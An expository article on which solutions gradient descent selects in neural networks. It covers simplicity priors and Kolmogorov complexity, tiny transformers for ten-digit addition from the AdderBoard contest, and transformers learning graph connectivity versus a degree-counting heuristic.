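# Which solutions gradient descent selects in large neural networks, and what small networks can represent

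## What a network can represent and what training finds

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Networks in use today have from a few thousand to many billions of them. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as the label "frog". The weights act as multipliers and thresholds in this arithmetic, so the same photograph may get a different label if the weights are different. Training is the search for weights that give the right outputs on a set of examples with known answers.

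The training loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it computes how fast the loss would change as each weight increased, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The update rule uses only training examples, although the purpose of training is good performance on other examples (generalisation).

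A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections. For a fixed architecture and size, the hypothesis space is the set of functions the network can compute across all possible settings of its weights. A function is representable if at least one setting computes it, whether or not any training run would find that setting.

### Three bits, five known rows

A function that takes three bits and returns one can be written as a table with eight rows, one for each input from 000 to 111. Each row holds a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. If the training data cover five rows, with 000, 001, 010 and 100 giving 0 and 011 giving 1, the data leave three rows unspecified, and 2^3 = 8 functions still fit.

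| 101 | 110 | 111 | A rule that fits the five known rows and gives these outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the input is 011 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | the second and third bits are both 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | the second bit is 1, and exactly one of the others is |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | the second bit is 1, and at least one of the others is |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the third bit is 1, and exactly one of the others is |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | the third bit is 1, and at least one of the others is |
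| 1 | 1 | 0 | exactly two bits are 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | at least two bits are 1 |

On every open row, four of the eight functions give 0 and four give 1, so a vote among them is a tie. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general form by counting. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m known rows, k^(n−m) functions fit, and they split evenly over the k outputs at every unseen input. A learner that weights all of these functions equally therefore predicts at chance on unseen inputs, however much data it is given. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, simulated such a learner on functions of seven bits. It picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit 64 of the 128 rows, and it did no better than guessing on the other 64.

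A bigger network does not settle which function to choose. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a construction with 2n + d weights that can produce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. For the three-bit table, that makes 19 weights. Three of them turn each input into a distinct position on a line, say 0 to 7. Eight hidden units follow, each with a threshold just below one of the positions, and each outputs zero for every position below its threshold. Position 0 switches on only the first unit, so that unit's output weight sets the answer for 000. The second unit's output weight then sets the answer for 001 without changing the answer for 000, and the remaining units work the same way. The network can therefore represent all 256 functions, including all eight in the table, so knowing what it can represent does not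 help choose among them. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same objection to the well-known theorems that neural networks can approximate any function, noting that histograms can too.

Using a smaller network can rule out some of the eight functions. A single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the three bits exceeds a cutoff, can compute only five of them. It cannot compute the three rules that contain the word "exactly", so training cannot find the true rule if it is one of those three.

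For any task, we therefore need to ask separately whether the network can represent the solution and, if so, whether training selects it over the other functions that fit the data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well.

Training can fail to learn a function that the network can represent, and parity is an example. The parity of k chosen bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. This rule takes one line of code, and a modest network can represent it. But according to the literature review in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of parity learning from noisy data, Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that training fails on fixed parities for networks with one hidden layer, with guarantees of failure exponential in k. The review also cites successes, including a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach that gradient-trained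 networks can learn parities when the inputs follow a suitable non-uniform distribution, so the difficulty does not come from the function alone.

### Networks that fit random labels

For a long time, the standard account of generalisation was about the size of the hypothesis space. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out this classical theory for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Its central quantity is capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there are plenty of examples, then with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on new data as on the training data, so low training error is a reliable sign of low error on new data. But a small class may contain no good function, as with the threshold unit above.

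Zhang and colleagues tested whether this account applied to the networks then in use. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained a standard image network with 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image, without changing the optimiser's settings. The network fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on test images, which is about chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels, also without any explicit penalty, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly and scored 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

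If the hypothesis space were small enough for the classical guarantee, a network with high error on new data would also have high error in training. The network trained on random labels had high error only on new data. SGD found that solution, so the solutions it can reach are not confined to a small, well-behaved part of the space. A limit on what the network can fit therefore cannot explain the gap between 85.75% and 9.78% test accuracy.

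Regularisers, the usual means of constraining a large model, did not explain why the networks performed well on new data. With random cropping of the images and weight decay (a small shrinking of all weights at every step), test accuracy on the true labels was 89.05%. Without either, it was about three points lower. Most of the networks fitted random labels even with weight decay, though one, a small version of AlexNet, did not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the error on new data.

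This is why researchers shifted their attention from what a network can fit to which solution training selects. An overparameterised network, one with more weights than it needs to fit its training data, has many interpolating solutions, meaning weight settings that fit every training example. Some of these solutions generalise badly. A network that can fit 50,000 random labels can almost certainly also fit the true labels on the training images while giving wrong labels to most of the test images. Training does not select such a solution, and a bound on capacity cannot explain why. The later finding of double descent, where test error falls a second time as models grow past the size needed to fit the data, made the capacity-based account even harder to apply.

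### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The usual proposal is that training selects simple solutions. The best-known formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A table with a million rows of coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, since there is no shorter way to describe it than to list it. The table for parity on twenty bits also has about a million rows, but a program of a few dozen or a few hundred bits can compute it, depending on the machine.

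Few functions can be computed by a short program. There are 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits but fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one function in 268 million has such a program. A learner that is equally likely to choose any function will nearly always choose one without a pattern.

By contrast, the universal prior is a simplicity prior, which favors simpler functions. Before any data arrive, it gives each function a weight of 2^(−K(f)). Each extra bit in a function's shortest program halves its weight, so a function that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. When data arrive, the learner discards the functions that do not fit and rescales the weights of the rest. In Ray Solomonoff's original 1964 scheme, the weight comes from all the programs that produce the data, not just the shortest. It amounts to the probability of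 generating such a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit.

K depends on the machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so the values of K on two machines differ by at most a constant that does not depend on f. A constant of a few hundred bits is small for a million-row table, but for the three-bit table it can decide which function is simplest. One can build a machine on which "exactly two bits are 1" has the shortest program of all 256 functions, and another on which "at least two" does. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that for a fixed sequence, the complexities on two machines can differ by any amount, depending on which machines one chooses. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code. They propose measuring program length relative to the information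 a learner already has, which makes the dependence explicit but does not remove it.

K is also uncomputable. Proving that no shorter program gives f requires knowing what every shorter program eventually outputs, but some of them run forever, and no general procedure can identify which. A short program for f gives an upper bound on K(f), but in general nobody can confirm that it is the shortest. Experimenters therefore use computable substitutes. Mingard and colleagues write a function's outputs as one long string and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts repeated stretches. This measure detects repetition well, but some strings have short programs without having any repetition it can detect.

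### Simple functions, short programs, small weights

People who say that networks prefer simple solutions may have any of three properties in mind, and the properties come apart.

A function can be simple in its behaviour, for example by being smooth or close to a straight line. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of simplicity by the degree of a polynomial that represents the network. Parity has a short program but is as far from smooth as a function can be, since flipping any one of the chosen bits flips the answer. Ebtekar and colleagues give the more familiar example of rounding down to the nearest ten, which is easy to program but which low-degree polynomials fit very poorly.

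A network's weights can be small in number or in size. Having few weights does not guarantee limited capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat the textbook example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter but infinite capacity, because the digits of α can hold any amount of information. Size is commonly measured by the weight norm, often the sum of the squared weights. In a network of the kind described above, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by ten (its threshold included) and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes the norm but not the function. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with a linear method on handwritten digits, where better preprocessing halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The two norms belong to different input features, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that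 a norm means little apart from its parametrisation.

Small networks and short programs are related, since a small feedforward network can directly encode a small logic circuit. But Ebtekar and colleagues treat the two as different, and leave open whether a bias towards functions that narrow networks can compute extends to short programs in general.

Sterkenburg and colleagues stress a further difficulty: they know of no theorem that connects generalisation to the simplicity of an individual function, as the classical theorems do for the simplicity of a class of functions. A preference for simple interpolating solutions therefore amounts to an assumption about the world or the data. That seems right, but the assumption need not be a bad one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that a preference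 for low complexity is enough to learn from low-complexity data.

### Four sources of selection

If training favours some interpolating solutions over others, the bias can come from the data, an explicit penalty, the architecture or the optimiser.

The data determine which functions fit and whether a preference among them helps on test data. The two CIFAR-10 runs without penalties differed only in their labels, and test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with random ones. No preference could have helped in the second run, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new images.

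An explicit penalty is a term that the designer adds to the loss, and weight decay is the standard example. It can matter a great deal in particular problems, although it improved test accuracy by only a few points in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

A network's architecture favors some functions before training begins. The map from weight settings to functions (the parameter-function map) sends many settings to the same function, and some functions get far more settings than others, so random weights produce some functions far more often than others. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an informal online discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, Lucius offers a bold version of this idea, in which weight settings play the part of programs, simpler functions take up exponentially more of the weight space, and fitting a large network is a rough approximation to using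 the universal prior. Dmitry objects that what SGD can find matters at least as much. His example is parity, which has a compact solution that training does not reach. Lucius accepts the point and calls his own account a simplified toy story.

When there is no explicit penalty, the optimiser's influence on which solution training finds is called implicit bias. The clearest case is a linear model with more weights than examples, which has infinitely many exact fits. Zhang and colleagues show that if SGD starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest norm. Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to deep networks, because the architecture could be the main influence on which solutions training finds. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared SGD with random sampling of weights that fit the training data,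 and found that SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600.

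## Ten-digit addition: networks set by hand and networks trained

One way to measure the gap between representing a task and learning it is to compare the smallest network that can do the task with parameters set by hand to the smallest that training can find. In early 2026, programmers and researchers did this for adding two ten-digit numbers, in an online contest called AdderBoard. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs it, had asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that got at least 99% of sums right. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Contestants soon built networks much smaller than either.

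A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, which here are mostly digits, and turns each one into a short list of numbers, its embedding. It then adds a positional encoding that marks the token's place in the sequence. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. It sets the weights by comparing a list of numbers computed at the current position (the query) with a list computed at each of the positions being averaged (the key). A small feedforward network processes the result, and the transformer gives every possible next token a score. The token with the highest score is added to the sequence and the transformer runs again, so it produces the answer one digit at a time.

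An AdderBoard entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 held-out random sums exactly right. The checking program also tests it on ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries. The entry must contain an attention layer, and the code that runs it must not do any of the addition. An entry's size is its number of distinct parameters, so a number used in several places counts once. Learned positional encodings count toward the size, but fixed ones don't.

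The contest lists hand-coded networks separately from trained ones, whose weights come from a general-purpose learning algorithm. In the April 2026 copy, the smallest hand-coded network has 10 parameters and the smallest trained one has 62, and both score 100%. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters that is not on that list, though its 67-parameter predecessor is. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a 5-parameter design. An AI agent worked out its five values from the contest rules in eight minutes, without gradient descent. With these two results, the smallest trained network is about eleven times the size of the smallest hand-set one, compared with about six times on the April list.

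### Align, add, carry

Sanyal (2026), in *Smallest GPT for addition*, writes the task as a rule repeated at each place. Number the digits from the units upwards, and let c be the carry, with c_0 = 0. Then

z_i = (x_i + y_i + c_(i−1)) mod 10, and c_i = 1 if x_i + y_i + c_(i−1) is at least 10, otherwise 0.

A network must bring the digits x_i and y_i together, add them, and find the carry from the previous place. Ganesan's 5-parameter design is small enough for a reader to trace all three steps.

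The input lists both numbers with the units digit first, each followed by a zero, so matching digits are 11 tokens apart. The positional encoding repeats every 11 tokens, so matching digits get the same code and one part of the attention layer can pick out the current pair. To add the pair, the network treats each digit as a number of steps around a dial, with ten steps to a full turn. Seven steps plus five more end at 2, which gives the sum mod 10 without extra parameters.

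To find the carry, a second part of the attention layer reads the previous pair of digits and the answer digit that the network has just written. The pair's sum minus the written digit is 9 or 10 if that place produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it did not, so one threshold between 0 and 9 is enough to detect a carry. In 999 + 1, the units sum to 10 and the network writes 0, so the difference is 10. The tens digits are 9 and 0, and with the carry the network writes 0 again, so the difference is 9. A carry can cross all ten places this way, even though the network reads only the previous place at each step.

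Other hand-set networks use a different algorithm. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a 36-parameter model with no carry step. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one digit to the next, so the weighted average of the digits is proportional to the sum of the two numbers. The network then subtracts what it has already written and picks the digit that best fits the remainder. The model runs in double precision because one number inside it must hold 11 decimal digits, and standard 32-bit arithmetic holds about seven. Its designer doubts that a transformer could learn this method, because the very large scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision.

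### How the 57-parameter model adds

Zarechnev's model has one layer. Each position carries five numbers, two for the digit and three for its place.

| Part | Parameters | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Digit embedding | 3 | places the ten digits along an arc of a circle |
| Two special positions | 6 | mark the equals sign and the final carry digit |
| Query and key weights | 12 | compare places, to find the matching digits |
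| Rotation angle | 1 | shifts attention to the next place |
| Attention output | 10 | writes the averaged digits back into the five numbers |
| Feedforward weights | 10 | feed two hidden units that detect a carry |
| Shared matrix | 10 | does three jobs, including the final scoring of digits |
| Normalisation | 5 | rescales the five numbers at three points |

Matching digits again share a place code, which is fixed and so adds nothing to the parameter count. Queries and keys use the same 12 weights, which alone would make attention symmetric between positions, so the model also rotates the queries by a learned angle of 28.0°. This rotation makes the position of the last digit written attend to the next pair of input digits.

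The digits 0 to 9 lie about 7.7° apart on the arc. According to *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the predecessor model, this arrangement helps because height along the arc rises with the digit and attention splits about equally between the two digits being added. The height of their average therefore encodes x + y, and the two hidden units switch when the sum reaches 10. Zarechnev reports that with only one hidden unit, accuracy on single tokens does not exceed 60%.

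The trained model probably passes carries through its own earlier output, although Zarechnev's *MicroAdder* is inconsistent about this. Its introduction says that a one-layer model cannot do so and must read carries off the input digits, but a later passage says that the trained model does. The model writes the units first, so the previous answer digit is available, and Ganesan's design uses it. Without that digit, a single attention head would have to weight all the lower digits by their powers of ten, as the double-precision design does.

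### Rare carries and a late jump

Random sums contain few long carries. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so each further place makes the chain ten times rarer. A network can exploit this by estimating the carry from a few neighbouring places. If it uses two places to the right, it fails only when both pairs add up to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them. It then gets about one digit in 200 wrong, and about 4% of whole sums. With three places, it gets about one sum in 300 wrong, which would pass the 99% threshold. The ten edge cases test for this shortcut, and the 57-parameter model gets all 10,010 test sums right. Large language models appear to use only one digit of lookahead, and they make errors where carries cascade, according to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025).

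Zarechnev describes training in phases. Over roughly the first 20,000 steps, the model gets 50–70% of tokens right but almost no complete sums. Zarechnev calls this memorisation, but 57 parameters can hardly store many sums. The model learns something closer to a lookup for individual digits. Then the share of fully correct sums jumps from zero to over 90% within a few thousand steps, a late jump known as grokking. After some instability, accuracy settles at 100%. For the 57-parameter model, the jump came at step 44,000 of 60,000, and the whole run took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

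The jump occurred only with some random seeds. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of random examples. With 75 parameters, only about one seed in ten succeeded. In those runs, 30% of the examples had heavy carries, and the program removed them once token accuracy passed 90%. With a much higher share of carry examples, that rule caused a cycle in which accuracy fell after the program removed them and recovered after it restored them, which triggered their removal again. Zarechnev therefore raised the share to 80% but reduced it on a fixed schedule. In the code repository, under the username evindor, the schedule for the smaller models lowers the share from 80% at step 15,000 to zero at step 45,000.

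After the change, all three seeds tried at 74 parameters succeeded. At the old rate this would happen only once in a thousand tries, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But the new rate may still be well below 100%, since a method that works half the time would succeed on all three seeds one time in eight. Zarechnev changed the share and the schedule together, so the runs do not separate their effects. The repository lists a single working seed for the 57-parameter model and no success rate. MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, an independent demonstration of a small transformer learning addition, also warns that the timing of the jump, and whether it comes at all, can vary greatly with the seed.

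### Which digits a transformer learns first

Sanyal trained the same 296-parameter network in two ways, using five seeds for each. Training directly on ten-digit sums struggled to pass 97% accuracy. Training first on sums of two to ten digits and then on ten-digit sums alone exceeded 99%. The extra stage added 10,000 training examples, which may account for part of the gain. The network also had less to learn than an AdderBoard entry because corresponding digits were already paired in its input.

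Sanyal's explanation is that an error in the tenth digit does not indicate which carry went wrong. He compares addition with a task for which Wang and colleagues proved in 2025 that learning from final answers alone requires data or computation that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, while training on shorter chains removes the problem. The comparison overstates the difficulty of addition, because nine times out of ten the two digits at a place alone determine whether it produces a carry, so most of the signal travels only one place.

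Short sums may help for a different reason, the order in which transformers learn digits. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 10.63 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999 and tracked each digit of the answer. People start with the units because carries move upwards from there. The transformers learned the thousands digit first and worked down to the units. They kept this order even when they had to write the units first, and training then took longer.

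Zhao and colleagues trace the order to correlations in the data. If the other numbers in a sum are random, knowing any one input digit doesn't help to predict the units digit of the answer, which is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. At first, the only individual correlations are between the leading digits of the inputs and the first digit of the answer. Once the network has partly learned the carries, the lower digits begin to show correlations as well. For example, when two numbers are added and a place is known to produce a carry with none coming in, a 2 in that place means that the other digit is 8 or 9 and the answer digit is 0 or 1. With a 7 instead, the answer digit can be anything from 0 to 6.

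To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, with error rates near 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. Because the random labels might have disrupted training, they also trained with the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. Accuracy on the lower digits again stayed near chance. A network with millions of parameters can represent the units digit of a sum, so the failure was not due to the network's size.

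The AdderBoard networks add two numbers and are over 100,000 times smaller, so they may learn in a different order. But the result suggests why a mixture of lengths could help Sanyal's network. The top digit of a two-digit sum is the carry out of its second place, and the top digit of a three-digit sum is the carry out of its third. Shorter sums therefore put each carry in the top digit, where the correlation with the input is strongest. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* reports a comparable remedy for multiplication. A two-layer model that had failed under standard training reached 99% accuracy after its loss included a term for predicting running sums.

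### The discoverability gap

Zarechnev calls the difference between the smallest trained and hand-set networks the discoverability gap, and attributes it to SGD having to search for a solution that isn't given in advance. He puts the gap at a factor of 1.43, comparing his 57-parameter trained network with a 40-parameter hand-set one. Compared with the five-parameter hand-set design, the same trained network is larger by a factor of 11.4. Nobody has shown that five parameters is the minimum for a hand-set network or that 57 is the minimum for a trained one, so neither ratio measures a fixed property of addition.

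There is still good evidence that some solutions are easy to write down but hard to train. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu worked out that about ten parameters should be enough for a network that replaces attention with short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring positions). The construction needs weights in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100. Liu found such ratios hard to learn, and some hidden units can get stuck at zero early in training, so the network he trained has 181 parameters. Its weights ended up in roughly the right ratio. The extra parameters plausibly made a known solution easier to reach.

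The AdderBoard results fit less well with the idea that training needs extra parameters. In early entries, several researchers saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters. Papailiopoulos's page still records this drop, but later entries train successfully with less than a tenth as many parameters. In Zarechnev's experiments, sharing one set of normalisation weights limited a 170-parameter version to 61.5% accuracy but worked at 74 parameters. This shows that a constraint that blocks training in one design can be harmless in a smaller one. The versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that smaller networks train better.

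The clearest evidence comes from runs with the size fixed at 75 parameters. About one seed in ten solved the task, so the architecture can represent addition, and the other runs failed because training did not find a solution. Better training examples then fixed most of this problem without a larger network. A parameter count is therefore little help in judging whether training can find a solution, unless the training recipe and the number of seeds are also given. Training the hand-set architectures from random weights over many seeds, then adding parameters one group at a time, would test the effect of size more directly.

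The counts also depend on the contest's rules, which count a reused number only once. If Zarechnev's shared matrix, query and key weights and normalisation weights counted once per use, the total would rise from 57 parameters to 99. The designer of the 36-parameter network calls what counts "obviously opinion" and gives totals from 95 down to about 12 for versions of the design. The programmer of *TinyAdder* reached nine by merging equal values aggressively, and admits to pushing the rules. The investment firm Paradigm has a stricter parallel contest. Its *About the Addition Competition* counts frozen parameters and most stored constants, though it too counts shared weights once. In Ganesan's project, AI agents cut the count from five to one within minutes by turning four weights into constants in the code. A stricter counter then restored the total to five.

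A count of distinct parameters measures how briefly the weights can be written once the code for the architecture is given. A designer can lower the count by moving information out of the weights and into the code, a weakness it shares with Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of machine. Both hand-set and trained entries benefit from this. The shared place codes in Zarechnev's model practically solve the alignment problem before training starts, and the carry-heavy examples target the task's known difficulty. He reached the design by inspecting trained weights over nine sessions and turning the patterns he found into fixed constraints. The 57 values came from SGD, after Zarechnev and an AI assistant had searched for an architecture in which SGD could find them.

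The entries have not been peer reviewed, and the *MicroAdder* repository describes its paper as a weekend project. Anyone can still check that a particular network adds correctly by downloading it and running the contest's checking program. The lack of review matters more for the success rates, which come from only a few seeds, and for the write-up's explanation of how the trained model handles carries, which is self-contradictory.

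## Graph connectivity: when depth and data decide between an algorithm and a heuristic

In the addition contest, training often missed a solution that the network could represent. A limit on what a network can represent can also affect training indirectly, by changing which solution best fits the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit exactly for one such case in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*.

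A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges joins them, and their distance is the number of edges on the shortest such path. Ye and colleagues define a graph's diameter as the largest distance between any two connected nodes. The network receives a graph with n nodes as an n × n table called the adjacency matrix, A. An entry of A is 1 if its row and column stand for the same node or for two nodes that share an edge, and 0 otherwise. The network must produce an n × n table of scores, in which a pair's score is positive if and only if the two nodes are connected.

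An ordinary two-layer transformer was trained on a billion random 20-node graphs, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. On new graphs of the same kind, it got all 400 entries right almost every time. It was then tested on graphs made of either two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (in a clique, every node shares an edge with every other), and it got almost none of them entirely right.

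The longest path in the two-chain graphs has nine edges. With two layers, the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed can handle graphs with a diameter of up to nine, so a lack of capacity does not seem to explain the failure.

### Each layer triples the reach

The simplified network is called a disentangled transformer. It keeps the attention layers but has no feedforward layers, and it places each layer's output beside the earlier ones instead of adding them together. It holds a table h with one row per node, which starts as the identity matrix I next to A. Each layer computes

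(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

and appends the result to h. Here W holds the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of all the n × n blocks in h.

Setting W to the identity matrix is enough to solve the task. The first layer then turns [I, A] into [I, A, (I + A²)/n, (A + A³)/n]. An entry of A^k counts the ways to get from one node to another in k moves, where staying put also counts as a move. It is therefore positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. For five nodes in a row, numbered 1 to 5, the rows for node 1 are:

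| From node 1 to node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways in one move (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ways in two moves (A²) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ways in three moves (A³) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Score with one layer | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Score with two layers | 12.6 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

With one layer, node 5 gets a score of zero, so the network wrongly treats it as unconnected to node 1. The second layer corrects this.

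The reach triples with each layer because attention compares rows and then copies them. At the start, the row for node 1 has positive entries for nodes 1 and 2, and the row for node 3 has them for nodes 2, 3 and 4. The two rows overlap at node 2, so node 1 attends to node 3 and adds in its row, which includes node 4. If each row reaches r edges, the rows of two nodes can overlap when the nodes are up to 2r edges apart, and copying adds another r. After L layers, the reach is 3^L edges.

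Ye and colleagues also prove that no other choice of non-negative weights does better. Suppose that, on some graph, a layer matches two unconnected nodes. The mistake persists to the output because there are no negative numbers to cancel it. Combining the few nodes responsible for the mistake with a separate path of 3^L + 1 edges gives a new graph on which the network is also wrong. If the network never makes such a mistake, its reach can at most triple with each layer, so it gives a score of zero to two connected nodes 3^L + 1 edges apart. Either way, it fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1, provided there are enough nodes to build one.

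The limit still held in training, where the weights could be negative. Two-layer disentangled transformers were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer ones on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. The standard two-layer transformer, which the proof does not cover, also stopped being reliable at nine edges.

### Depth limits beyond the simplified model

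Such limits generally arise because a transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of parallel steps, however long its input is. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey results that compare transformers to circuits of fixed depth. They stress that small modelling choices, such as the type of attention or the numerical precision, can greatly change what a transformer can compute in theory.

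Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough for connectivity. Their construction handles any graph of up to 128 nodes with 32 layers and up to 2.1 billion nodes with 80, so every two additional layers double the maximum size. These depths are sufficient, but a better construction might need fewer layers. They are not comparable with 3^L, because Ye and colleagues give the network each node's whole row of A as a single token, which requires the network's width to be at least the number of nodes.

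If certain conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fixed depth is enough to decide connectivity for graphs of every size. One of these conjectures concerns many machines that each store a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), every known method for deciding connectivity in sparse graphs this way needs a number of rounds that grows with log n, and researchers conjecture that this is unavoidable. These limits apply to a single pass through the network. A language model gets further passes when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back in, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that for connectivity the number of steps must grow faster than log n.

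### Two parts of the weights

Nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so a good network should treat them all alike. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer does this, each n × n block of W has one value along its diagonal and one value everywhere else, so the block equals aI + bJ, where J is a matrix of ones.

The aI part, which Ye and colleagues call the algorithmic channel, matches only nodes whose rows overlap, and it carries out the algorithm in the table above. The bJ part is the heuristic channel. It adds up each row and multiplies the totals, regardless of which nodes the rows have in common. A node's row in A adds up to its degree, which is the number of edges it has plus one for the node itself, so two nodes with degrees d and e get a match of b·d·e.

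Degrees predict connectivity well in random graphs, where nodes with many edges mostly belong to the same large cluster. In a graph made of two separate cliques of ten nodes, degrees can't show which nodes are connected, because every row adds up to 10 and so every pair of nodes gets 100b, whether or not they are in the same clique.

### How distant pairs reward the heuristic

The training result follows from the slope of the loss. In the analysis, a score z becomes a predicted probability of connection, φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. Increasing b raises scores and never lowers them. Raising the score of an unconnected pair increases the loss at a constant rate, which we can call 1. Raising the score of a connected pair reduces the loss at a rate of (1 − φ)/φ, which is 9 when φ is 0.1, 1 when φ is 0.5, and about 0.01 when φ is 0.99.

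Early in training, the network assigns low probabilities to most connected pairs, so the gradient increases both a and b. Once the network assigns high probabilities to the easy pairs, they have little effect on b, and the constant penalty from unconnected pairs pushes b back towards zero.

Connected pairs more than 3^L edges apart disrupt this balance. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of exactly zero however large a becomes, so only the heuristic channel can reduce the loss on them, and their pull on b stays strong throughout training. A network can fit its training data with the algorithm alone if the data contains no such pairs, but if it contains many, the network lowers its loss by also counting degrees.

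This is why a network can fail on graphs that it could handle exactly. The same weights process every graph, so a heuristic learned from graphs beyond the limit also affects the scores on graphs within it. A preference for simple or complicated functions isn't needed to explain this choice, because the exact algorithm fits the training data worse than a mixture of the algorithm and the heuristic does. In the three-bit example at the start, by contrast, eight functions fitted the data equally well.

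The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers disentangled transformers with non-negative weights that already have the form aI + bJ, trained on the exact average loss over all random graphs with a small penalty on large weights. It shows that b ends at zero if, where training settles, the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones. It assumes this condition rather than deriving it from the share of graphs within the limit. Ye and colleagues also conclude that such a network attains the full reach of 3^L, but the lemma they cite shows only that the reach cannot exceed 3^L.

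For graphs beyond the limit, the formal result covers those in which a path links every pair of nodes. Such graphs must have been very rare in the experiment with 20 nodes, since at an edge probability of 8% about four nodes per graph have no edges. A disconnected graph can contain a distant pair that rewards the heuristic, but its unconnected pairs penalize it, and the theorem does not determine which effect is stronger. The experiments therefore have to show whether the mechanism matters in practice.

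### Restricting the training graphs

In their closest look at training, Ye and colleagues used a one-layer disentangled transformer, whose limit is three edges, and 4,096 random graphs with eight nodes. They started from random weights and did not constrain their form, but the weights still came close to aI + bJ. The heuristic channel's share of the weights grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps and then shrank, as the analysis predicts, but did not disappear. When the researchers removed all graphs with a diameter above three, the algorithmic channel's share rose to nearly 100%.

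A few graphs beyond the limit did no harm. In theory, any positive b makes the network imperfect because it gives every pair a positive score, but the network was still perfect on two-chain graphs when the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

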